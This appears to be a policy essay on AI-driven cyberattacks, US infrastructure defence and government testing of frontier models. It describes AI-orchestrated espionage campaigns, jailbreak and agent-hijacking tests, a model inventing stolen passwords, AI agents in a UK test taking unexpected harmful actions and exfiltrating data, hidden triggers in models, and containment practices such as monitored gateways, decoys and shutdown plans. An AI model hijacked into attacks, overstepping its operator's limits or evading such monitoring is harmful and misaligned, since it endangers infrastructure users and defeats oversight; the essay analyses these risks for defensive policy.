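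Models can also carry out longer operations without help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built two simulated networks for models to attack. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The table combines AISI's spring 2026 results with those for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

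| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

With only ten attempts, the newer version of Mythos Preview would come out at least three successes ahead more than 10 percent of the time even if the two versions were equally able. The first completion of each network is firmer evidence, because no earlier model had completed it.

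Small gains in reliability also make long attacks much more likely to succeed. If every step were equally hard, a model that finished a 32-step attack in 30 percent of its attempts would succeed at each step about 96.3 percent of the time. At 98.4 percent per step, it would finish 60 percent of its attempts.

These networks were small, nobody was defending them, and AISI gave the models their initial access. A real defender has a chance to notice each step. If that chance is 5 percent per step, an attacker completes 32 steps unnoticed only 19 percent of the time. At 10 percent per step, that falls to 3 percent. Monitoring is valuable even when each alarm is unreliable, provided somebody can respond before the attack is over.

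### Attacks outside the laboratory

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The model sometimes made things up, claiming to have found passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail to check its account.

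A larger case followed eleven months later, with evidence from a company that had not made the model. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes attacks by a group that the American security company links to China. The group used ARTEX, free software that lets a language model plan and carry out an intrusion, mostly with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In 11 days the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers and American defence and semiconductor companies. A person chose the goals and stepped in at decision points.

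It is less clear how many of the attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine organisations. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), CrowdStrike also told the news site CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140, including cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. The same article reports that a hacker typing by hand issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. ARTEX may waste most of its commands, but it lets one operator keep many more attacks going at once.

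AI probably saves attackers the most on labour. CrowdStrike counted about 1.4 billion input tokens in a single intrusion, which would cost $420 at an illustrative price of 30 cents per million.

In Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that the main danger was the speed and scale of familiar kinds of attack, and that organisations with good round-the-clock monitoring could still detect them. CrowdStrike sells that monitoring, but a competitor's evidence also supports his view. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Google's researchers had seen no hacking done entirely without human direction, and that Microsoft found another China-aligned group sometimes went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. At that speed,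 a small utility whose only computer technician works during the day could lose control of its network overnight.

### Project Glasswing

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of organisations instead of putting it on general sale. The programme, called Project Glasswing, included Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and was meant to let members find and repair flaws in their own products before attackers had a similar tool. The repairs benefit anyone who uses those products, including rural hospitals outside the programme.

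Restricted access gives defenders only a short head start. By May, GPT-5.5 had passed 71.4 percent of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, and Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. The restriction therefore helps only if defenders use the time to fix their systems.

Software flaws take longer to repair than to find. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and a model can send them more reports than they can read. A published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was. According to iTnews, criminals claimed last year that they had used an AI tool against flaws in Citrix equipment within hours of their announcement. If utilities take months to install repairs, faster discovery could leave them worse off for a while, whoever is attacking. This is the most serious way the measure could fail at home.

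Glasswing also lets a private company decide whom to protect first. CISA, the federal agency responsible for helping infrastructure operators defend themselves, did not get early access to Mythos, although other agencies did, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

### Executive Order 14409 and the clearinghouse

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, covers infrastructure as well as the testing of new models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out the infrastructure provisions in full. The order gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance to speed up the defence of civilian federal networks. CISA also had to help state and local authorities and operators such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" obtain security tools, including the most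 capable models where appropriate. Budget officials had to look for grant money that could support AI tools for finding flaws.

The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The clearinghouse coordinates scanning so that companies don't waste effort on the same program, checks that reported flaws are real, ranks them so that software makers know which are urgent, and helps distribute the repairs. It opened in July under the name Gold Eagle. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that it would use models including Mythos, and that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute had helped build its reporting system.

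The order imposes duties only on federal agencies, so operators and AI companies take part voluntarily. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a purely voluntary system would put banks and national security at risk, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Bessent replied that the order balanced innovation and safety well.

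The Treasury's leading role also drew criticism from the president's own party. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, asked why CISA was not in charge. Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, replied that financial gain was behind the biggest AI threats and that the Treasury had separate legal powers. Bessent pointed out that banks have the strongest security departments. But banks have little in common with water plants, which cannot switch off their pumps to install an update, and the Treasury has had few reasons to learn how those plants work.

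Another objection, raised in a CyberScoop opinion article, is that the clearinghouse could become a committee that finds more problems than it solves unless officials design it around repairs. Even after the clearinghouse ranks a flaw, a hospital still needs an engineer to fix it and a night when it can restart its systems. By late November the White House was citing Gold Eagle's work coordinating the search for flaws and widening access to models. The number of flaws that operators had repaired because of it would be a better measure of success.

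### Who tells whom

Companies hesitate to report weaknesses because the information could help a competitor, a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduced this risk by protecting companies from certain lawsuits when they shared signs of an attack with each other or the government. Congress let the law lapse in the autumn of 2025 and then revived it only temporarily. A permanent renewal would cost almost nothing and would become more valuable as attacks got faster, since a warning that arrives after three hours may be too late.

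The law does not settle what the government may do with the information. According to American Banker's *The catch in Trump’s new bank cybersecurity hub*, the Treasury had already promised banks that their scan results would stay private and away from regulators, which is hard to reconcile with a clearinghouse meant to share findings across government. A lawyer quoted there thought the biggest risk was handing over sensitive flaws without knowing who would see them. Gold Eagle could meet much of this objection by publishing rules that keep its reports out of enforcement cases.

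A law Congress passed in 2022 will require infrastructure operators to report major attacks to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA was still finishing the detailed rule in September 2026, according to Geller (2026), *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*.

### Basic protection at small utilities

Many successful attacks exploit old, basic mistakes. In the October campaign, the hackers got into a Greek government body partly by using keys from a 2022 file that apparently nobody had changed since. The FBI's Winter SHIELD programme lists ten actions, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, including stronger logins, repairing known weaknesses, replacing outdated equipment and keeping protected backups, none of which requires AI.

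Small utilities often lack even these protections. The Environmental Protection Agency said in 2024 that more than 70 percent of the water systems it had recently inspected were violating basic legal requirements, and that some still used default passwords.

An example with invented figures shows why a sensible manager might not buy protection. Basic protection costs a town's water utility $60,000 a year and halves the 5 percent annual chance of a serious attack. An attack would cost the utility $2 million, so the protection saves it $50,000 a year on average, less than the price. But an attack would also cost the town's shops, clinics and households $3 million. Counting everyone's losses, the protection saves $125,000 a year, about twice its price. If AI doubles the chance of an attack, the protection saves the utility alone $100,000 a year, more than the price.

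A subsidy or a legal requirement could close the gap between what the utility gains and what the town gains. Requirements have proved difficult to impose. In 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems. Three states sued, industry groups joined them, and the agency withdrew the instruction within months. A rule written for a big city can also bankrupt a village, so grants and shared technicians are probably a better start for the smallest systems.

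### A smaller CISA

Small operators rely on CISA for free scans, warnings and advice. The agency has lost roughly a third of its staff, nearly 1,000 people, since the start of 2025. Axios reported in May that the administration's budget proposal for 2027 would cut up to $707 million and 766 more jobs. In November, MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* put the proposed cut at $385 million and about 867 positions. The two accounts may start from different baselines, but either cut would be large for an agency that has already shrunk so much.

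The administration has since partly reversed course. On 25 November it said that CISA had added more than 200 people to essential roles, expected to hire more than 400 others in the coming months, and was now exempt from the usual hiring limits, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. Another 400 hires would leave the agency about 600 people short of its old size if the figure of nearly 1,000 already accounts for the 200, or about 400 short if it doesn't. Hiring is also slow, with about 250 recruits waiting for security clearance in September, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

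Michael LoSapio, the nominee to run CISA, told senators that spending on the right solutions reduces risk and that more money does not necessarily buy more security. Some experts doubted that CISA protected infrastructure well even before the cuts. However, the proposed reductions include the programmes that warn utilities about threats. Senator Elissa Slotkin pointed out that in July 2026 the agency identified a threat to water systems and briefed officials in the states.

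CISA will find it harder to replace lost experience and standing than to refill posts. The Brennan Center notes that nearly all of the agency's senior career officials have left, and the June order does not explain how CISA will find the people for its new work. When Trump announced his "Super Intelligence Force" in October to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators, it did not include CISA, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). Democrats in Congress have asked the government's auditors to examine the effects of the cuts, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026).

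Restoring the warning programmes passes the no-regret test more easily than Gold Eagle does, because the programmes are cheap and proven, and a utility can act on a warning the same day.

### The same weaknesses serve every attacker

A hospital with a weak login is vulnerable to any attacker. In 2024 a criminal gang shut down Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of American medical claims, and pharmacies and clinics across the country could not get paid. The head of its parent company told Congress the gang had used a stolen password on a system that lacked a second login check. In late 2023 hackers linked to Iran took over a pressure controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. American agencies said such devices had been reachable from the internet with their default passwords.

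AI tools have spread quickly among groups of this kind. CrowdStrike found four hacking groups that used versions of Claude and DeepSeek between May and August 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which relays a report in WIRED. One worked in Chinese, one in Spanish and English, one in Indonesian and one in Russian. The Spanish and English group attacked Argentine health care and compromised at least 15 organisations. The Russian and Indonesian speakers had less skill but still got into several targets. Google has seen extortion gangs using ARTEX. CrowdStrike thinks one person in China, with no confirmed link to the state, was probably behind ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial companies.

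Some attackers may be AI agents rather than people. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test. Mobile Europe's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents attempt cyber attacks in UK test* (2026) reports that AI agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unexpected and potentially harmful actions. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the case proves little about models in ordinary use. Still, together with the break-in at Hugging Face that month, it is a reason to secure critical infrastructure against stray agents.

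If every Chinese hacker stopped work tomorrow, Russian-speaking gangs and badly supervised AI agents would still threaten critical infrastructure. Most of the benefit at home, $B$, therefore holds whatever China intends, which is why basic login security, backups, warnings and quick repairs pass the test.

### Volt Typhoon and the price of hardening against a state

Volt Typhoon is the American name for a Chinese state campaign to infiltrate infrastructure networks. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI said that the hackers had entered communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the US and its territories, including Guam, and had kept their access to some for at least five years. The hackers were inside a small electric and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for more than 300 days. The agencies concluded with high confidence that the aim was to be able to disrupt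 services in a crisis or war, because many of the targets had little worth spying on. China denies the campaign exists. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had made remarks at a private meeting that the Americans took as an indirect admission that the campaign was linked to American support for Taiwan.

Defence against such a patient and well-funded group costs much more than changing passwords. Suppose the same invented water utility spends another $300,000 a year on new equipment and people to monitor it, and this halves the $20 million that a wartime attack would cost the town. The extra protection pays for itself if the annual chance of such an attack is above 3 percent. Many people who follow relations over Taiwan would put the chance lower. Next to a naval base, where an attack might do $200 million of damage, the protection pays for itself at a chance of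 only 0.3 percent. The government should therefore concentrate this spending on places that matter to the armed forces, or on equipment that many utilities share.

This part of the value depends on China, but hardly at all on whether Chinese leaders are sincere about AI. A government could fear losing control of superintelligence and still want to shut off Guam's water during a war over Taiwan. Evidence about Taiwan should therefore change the 3 percent figure, but someone who moves from the instrumental rival view to the sincere partner view has little reason to change it.

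Some preparation for attacks by foreign states also has considerable domestic value. CISA's CI Fortify programme helps operators keep essential services running through major disruptions. The staff at Aliquippa switched to manual operation when they lost their controller. A utility that practises this is also better prepared for a storm or a failed software update.

### Whether to repair a flaw or keep it

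The NSA defends American systems and also breaks into foreign ones. When it learns of a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, it can tell the maker, which protects everyone, or keep quiet and use the flaw for spying. American agencies have weighed such cases in a formal process for years. The June order makes the NSA an adviser to the clearinghouse and sets the clearinghouse's purpose as getting flaws fixed. It does not explicitly forbid officials to keep secret a flaw that a company has reported.

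Keeping software flaws secret is worth more to someone who sees China as a rival, since intelligence about a rival's laboratories could be very valuable. But others can steal the tools that exploit those flaws. The NSA kept a Windows flaw secret for years, until somebody stole its tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. A month later, North Korean hackers used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many hospitals had not installed it.

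AI probably strengthens the case for repairing software flaws rather than keeping them secret for use against rivals. In a 2017 RAND study, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart estimated that other people discover and disclose about 6 percent of a stock of secret flaws each year. At that rate, 83 percent would still be secret after three years. If AI raised the rate to 50 percent a year, only 12.5 percent would be. There is little reason to keep a flaw secret if a criminal using DeepSeek will find it within months, even if China is a determined rival.

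The clearinghouse also creates a new target, because attackers would want its list of unrepaired flaws in American infrastructure. On 4 December The New York Times reported that hackers linked to China were suspected of using ARTEX to enter systems connected with the FBI and the Agriculture Department, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. Beijing denies involvement, and investigators have not established what the hackers took. Gold Eagle should hold as few details of unrepaired flaws as it can, for as short a time as possible.

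### How the defences look from Beijing

A state that can withstand retaliation is freer to strike first. Chinese planners who count on Volt Typhoon's access to deter the United States could see its removal as preparation for war, and might be tempted to use the access before losing it. Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cyber conflict, argued in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that states often enter each other's networks for defensive reasons, but that the side that finds the intruder cannot tell whether the purpose is defensive. Trump has acknowledged that the United States also spies on China, telling Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us."

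Chinese officials would struggle to present a new password at an Ohio water plant as a threat. Securing systems steadily in peacetime is also less alarming than suddenly expelling Chinese hackers during a crisis over Taiwan, which is another reason to begin early. The provocative measures are those that reach abroad, such as entering Chinese networks to look for planned attacks. Their value depends heavily on China's intentions, so they do not belong on a no-regret list.

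American officials' language could do some harm and bring little benefit. According to the White House (2026), Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, spoke of "a wartime footing" at Gold Eagle's launch. A Chinese analyst could reasonably wonder whether a programme that searches the world's software for flaws, with the Pentagon's help, will repair all the flaws it finds. Publishing the repairs is the best way to ease that suspicion, because anyone can install them and Chinese hospitals and power companies run much of the same software. The drawback for the United States is that some Chinese networks become harder to spy on.

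## Government testing of American frontier models

Hospitals and water companies can prepare for a model that is good at hacking only if they learn what it can do before attackers get it. Developers test their own models, but they have a commercial incentive to judge them favourably. In the United States, a small centre inside NIST, which has had three names in three years, is responsible for testing them independently.

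### From safety institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to assess the risks of AI and publish tests for them. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let it test their models. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of regulations "used under the guise of national security", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

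After its renaming, CAISI continued to test American models for the help they could give with hacking and with biological or chemical weapons. It was also given the task of evaluating foreign models and checking them for hidden malicious behaviour. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their older agreements, so five companies were now taking part.

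Within a week, the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). White House officials had ordered CAISI to take it down while they finished an executive order on testing, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times.

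The centre has also struggled to keep a director. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, gave up Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the job in April, and the White House forced him out after four days. Officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

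By October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", and assessments of American and adversary systems. The centre must also guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation and help the United States dominate international standards. Promoting these companies abroad gives officials a reason to be lenient when judging their products.

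The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In estimating the cost of safety rules, Scott Alexander allowed $25 million for one large company's tests.

### How a test works

A developer first gives CAISI's testers access to an unreleased model. The developer often supplies a version with the safeguards reduced or removed, because testers cannot tell from a refusal whether the model could have answered. Experts from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow tests on classified systems.

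The testers then measure what the model can do. CAISI described its methods most fully in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), which compares that Chinese model with American ones. The report's main hacking test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets the vulnerable software and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for up to 16 abilities, from crashing the program to running any code. A second test consists of 285 difficult hacking puzzles.

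CAISI combines the scores from many tests into one rating, on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. In the simplest version of such a scale, a model rated $\theta$ solves a task of difficulty $d$ with probability

$P = \dfrac{1}{1 + 10^{(d-\theta)/400}}$

Chess ratings use the same formula. If one model solves a certain kind of task half the time, a model rated 200 points higher solves it 76 percent of the time, and one rated 400 points higher solves it 91 percent of the time. An analyst can find how far a Chinese model trails by comparing its release date with that of the American model with the same rating.

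CAISI's published tests for biology and chemistry are more limited. Its private set of sensitive biological questions measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct. This is a sensible test of safeguards, but it reveals little about how dangerous a model is, since a detailed recipe can be useless. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the chemical risks of models. It was the first test from Scale's partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government's classified tests may go further.

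The third stage tests the model as customers would get it, with all its safeguards on. CAISI makes 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking, first plainly and then with a *jailbreak*, wording designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules. It uses whichever of 30 public jailbreaks works best on each model and checks whether the answers contain anything useful. Another test measures *agent hijacking*. The model works through invented emails, calendars and documents containing hidden instructions, and the testers count how often it follows those instead of its user's.

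Finally, the testers tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides how to respond. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that, combined with hijacking, let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is the clearest evidence that testing has a benefit at home, $B$, that has nothing to do with China.

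A test that finds no dangerous ability is weaker evidence than a test that finds one. If a model completes a long attack in 5 percent of attempts, testers who let it try ten times have about a 60 percent chance of seeing only failures. A criminal who lets it try a hundred times will almost certainly succeed at least once. Checking only the final result can also mislead testers. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that an agent may book the right flight and still have made a huge mistake on the way, which testers miss unless they read every step.

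### Tests that escape

Tests of models with weakened safeguards can cause accidents, as the incidents at Anthropic and AISI showed. On 16 October 2026 CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents, and The Vanguard USA summarises these practices. The agencies define an incident as a case in which an AI agent, without instructions from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that break the limits its operator set.

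The agencies advise giving an agent only the access its task requires and a short list of permitted internet addresses, and routing all traffic through a monitored gateway. They say operators should plant decoys that reveal when an agent has gone outside its bounds, and have a plan for shutting agents down if the monitoring fails. Training or testing should resume only when senior leaders accept the risk. The agencies also ask companies to tell CAISI and the NSA about incidents and near misses and, where appropriate, to inform the public as early as feasible.

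Following this advice takes developers some engineering time and perhaps a few days after an incident. It prevents accidents that could stop work for much longer, so it is worth doing whatever China intends. But the advice is voluntary, and AI companies have much the same reasons as infrastructure operators to keep quiet about their failures.

### Thirty days before release

Executive Order 14409 also created a new testing process. In early May, the administration was reportedly considering a mandatory review of new models, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos. The order was then delayed over competition with China, and the version Trump signed on 2 June made testing voluntary.

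The law firm Ropes & Gray describes the procedure. A group of agencies led by the NSA had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the final decision about each model after consulting other officials. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before any "trusted partners" receive the model. The government and the developer together choose these partners, who get the model before the public does. The order states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence.

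The 60 days ended in early August, and the White House did not publish the framework. In October there was still no public definition of a covered frontier model and no stated criteria for trusted partners, as Mingyan Liu wrote in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A developer may therefore not know in advance whether its model will qualify as covered, and a company that fails to become a trusted partner cannot tell why a competitor succeeded.

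Thirty days is about 15 percent of a lead of six and a half months, so someone who thinks China is racing could reasonably object to the wait. The lead should shrink by much less than that, because delaying a release, unlike halting training, sets a developer back little technically, and the developer can run its own safety tests during the same weeks. The loss could approach the full thirty days if the government's tests started only after the developer's had finished, and the wait for trusted partners came after both. A published timetable would help to prevent this.

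Government access also gives thieves another place to steal the model from. The NSA lost control of one of its hacking tools in 2017. The order calls for confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against insiders, but Ropes & Gray notes that the details remained to be negotiated. Testing the model on the developer's servers, without taking a copy of the weights, avoids most of this risk.

Liu's main objection is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch its mistakes. She proposes bringing in government-funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have cleared staff and secure buildings and do not depend on developers for money. An extra assessor would take time, but without one the NSA might set the threshold too low and delay harmless models, or too high and give defenders no warning.

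A larger gap in the order is that its classified tests cover only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen might be no better than its predecessor at breaking into computers. CAISSI remains responsible for biological and chemical risks, with $10 million in funding.

### The DeepSeek evaluation and later tests

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and other agencies.

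The best American model did better than DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in programming and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow hidden malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models.

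CAISI's claim that DeepSeek costs more to use is less convincing, because it compares DeepSeek's best model with only one American model, which was 35 percent cheaper. Lutnick said "American AI dominates" when he announced the results, which gave Chinese officials an easy reason to dismiss them. The security results are harder to dismiss, because anyone can download the DeepSeek models and run similar tests.

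In the spring of 2026 CAISI found that a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, trailed the frontier by about eight months. In July it tested GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Overall the model performed similarly to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in hacking it performed similarly to an Anthropic model released only four months earlier. These are some of its scores, in percent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
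|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench (programming, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The Chinese model GLM-5.2 is about level with the American models on the science questions, but it gets about half of Mythos Preview's score on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private. Part of the difference could come from developers training on public questions, deliberately or by accident. But ExploitBench is also public and shows a large gap, so part of the difference is that the older tests have become too easy to separate good models. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 fell roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI placed it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Without private tests, the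 government would have to rely on developers' claims.

GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to build attacks in ExploitBench without stating a bad purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models did. However, none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. Because CAISI reported this good result for a Chinese model, the bad results it reported are more believable.

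A week after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 that July, British and American testers jointly published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 percent, but it never reached the final stage of running its own code. The best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished in one of ten attempts. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Kimi K3's overall hacking rating was also uncertain because it rested on ExploitBench alone.

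These tests also give the best public measurements of the US lead over China. Many arguments about what the US would give up by adopting safety measures depend on the size of that lead. Americans who want to slow AI development and those who want to speed it up both need these measurements, and neither group should have to rely on a company with a commercial interest in the results.

### Chinese models in American products

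CAISI needs a developer's permission to test an unreleased American model, but it can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on its own servers. Otherwise, both kinds of testing use the same people, test sets and machines. Testing Chinese models matters more now than in 2023, because American companies have built them into their products.

On 20 November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the economy, mainly because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American ones. Much of this use is hard to trace, since a company can download a model once, change it, rename it and pass it on inside another product. The committees obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere,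 which makes the programming tool Cursor.

The chairmen compare the models with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion replacing. The comparison is only partly fair, because Huawei's equipment needs continuing support from its maker, while an American company can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending any data to China. The committees also state that Chinese models no longer trail American ones in hacking by a safe six months. Their main evidence is an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, five months after Mythos appeared. The developer is a competitor, and five months is within the range of four to seven that AISI reported in July. Zhipu delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August because the model was so good at hacking, according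 to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Few buyers can check these models for themselves. A hospital that uses an AI product, for example, has no way to run ExploitBench or a hijacking test. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an essay by a former State Department official, Microsoft is the only major cloud provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, and it now leaves the evaluation of such models to its customers. The essay argues for regular public testing, which it estimates would cost $60 million a year. One public test can serve every buyer in the country, so it makes sense for taxpayers to fund it even though they don't fund most product testing.

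Testing can also miss flaws that depend on what a prompt mentions. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when a request mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Testers who never mention Tibet or Tiananmen would not detect this. An ordinary test would probably also miss a trigger that somebody had deliberately hidden in a model.

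Although the risk of deliberate sabotage depends on what China intends, criminals can exploit a model's poor resistance to hijacking no matter who made it or why. Most of the value of testing Chinese models therefore remains even if their developers mean no harm.

### Under the White House, or outside it

In June Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the executive order. The Hindustan Times story describes a struggle inside the administration, in which Cairncross and Bessent wanted security to count for more in testing, while some of their colleagues thought the order had given a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. David Sacks warned that an overzealous process would slow new releases whoever ran it. OpenAI wanted CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities.

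The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still came out in July and included American models for comparison. But in August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports, and in November the Associated Press still described it as having stopped. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

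Critics fear that the White House could change or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center objects that decisions that matter this much to the public need a public explanation. Supporters reply that a tiny office far from the president is easy to ignore, and that moving closer to him could bring it more influence and perhaps more money. Their argument has some merit, because a finding that a model can hack into banks is useful only if somebody with authority hears it quickly.

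Keeping the centre inside the Commerce Department has not protected it from politics. The White House removed Burns while he worked there. According to Just Security, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the department's leaders left the results unpublished for months. Wherever the centre sits in the government, a law could give it a director with a fixed term and require it to publish unclassified results by a deadline. Members of Congress had drafted bills to give the centre a legal basis, but none had passed by May. An informal reporting line is the worst of the three arrangements, because it gives the White House influence without making the White House answerable for the results.

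Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a different structure, in which a standards body would develop the tests with federal agencies (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The body would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. FINRA is funded by its members' fees, so a similar body would not depend on Congress for money. But AI companies would have more influence over it than over a government office.

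### What depends on China

The domestic benefits alone make testing American models worthwhile, even at several times the present budget. Sixty million dollars is about a quarter of 1 percent of the lowest price Alexander expected for training GPT-6. The Chinese component of the benefit, $D_r$, is small by comparison, and most of it depends on what the government shares.

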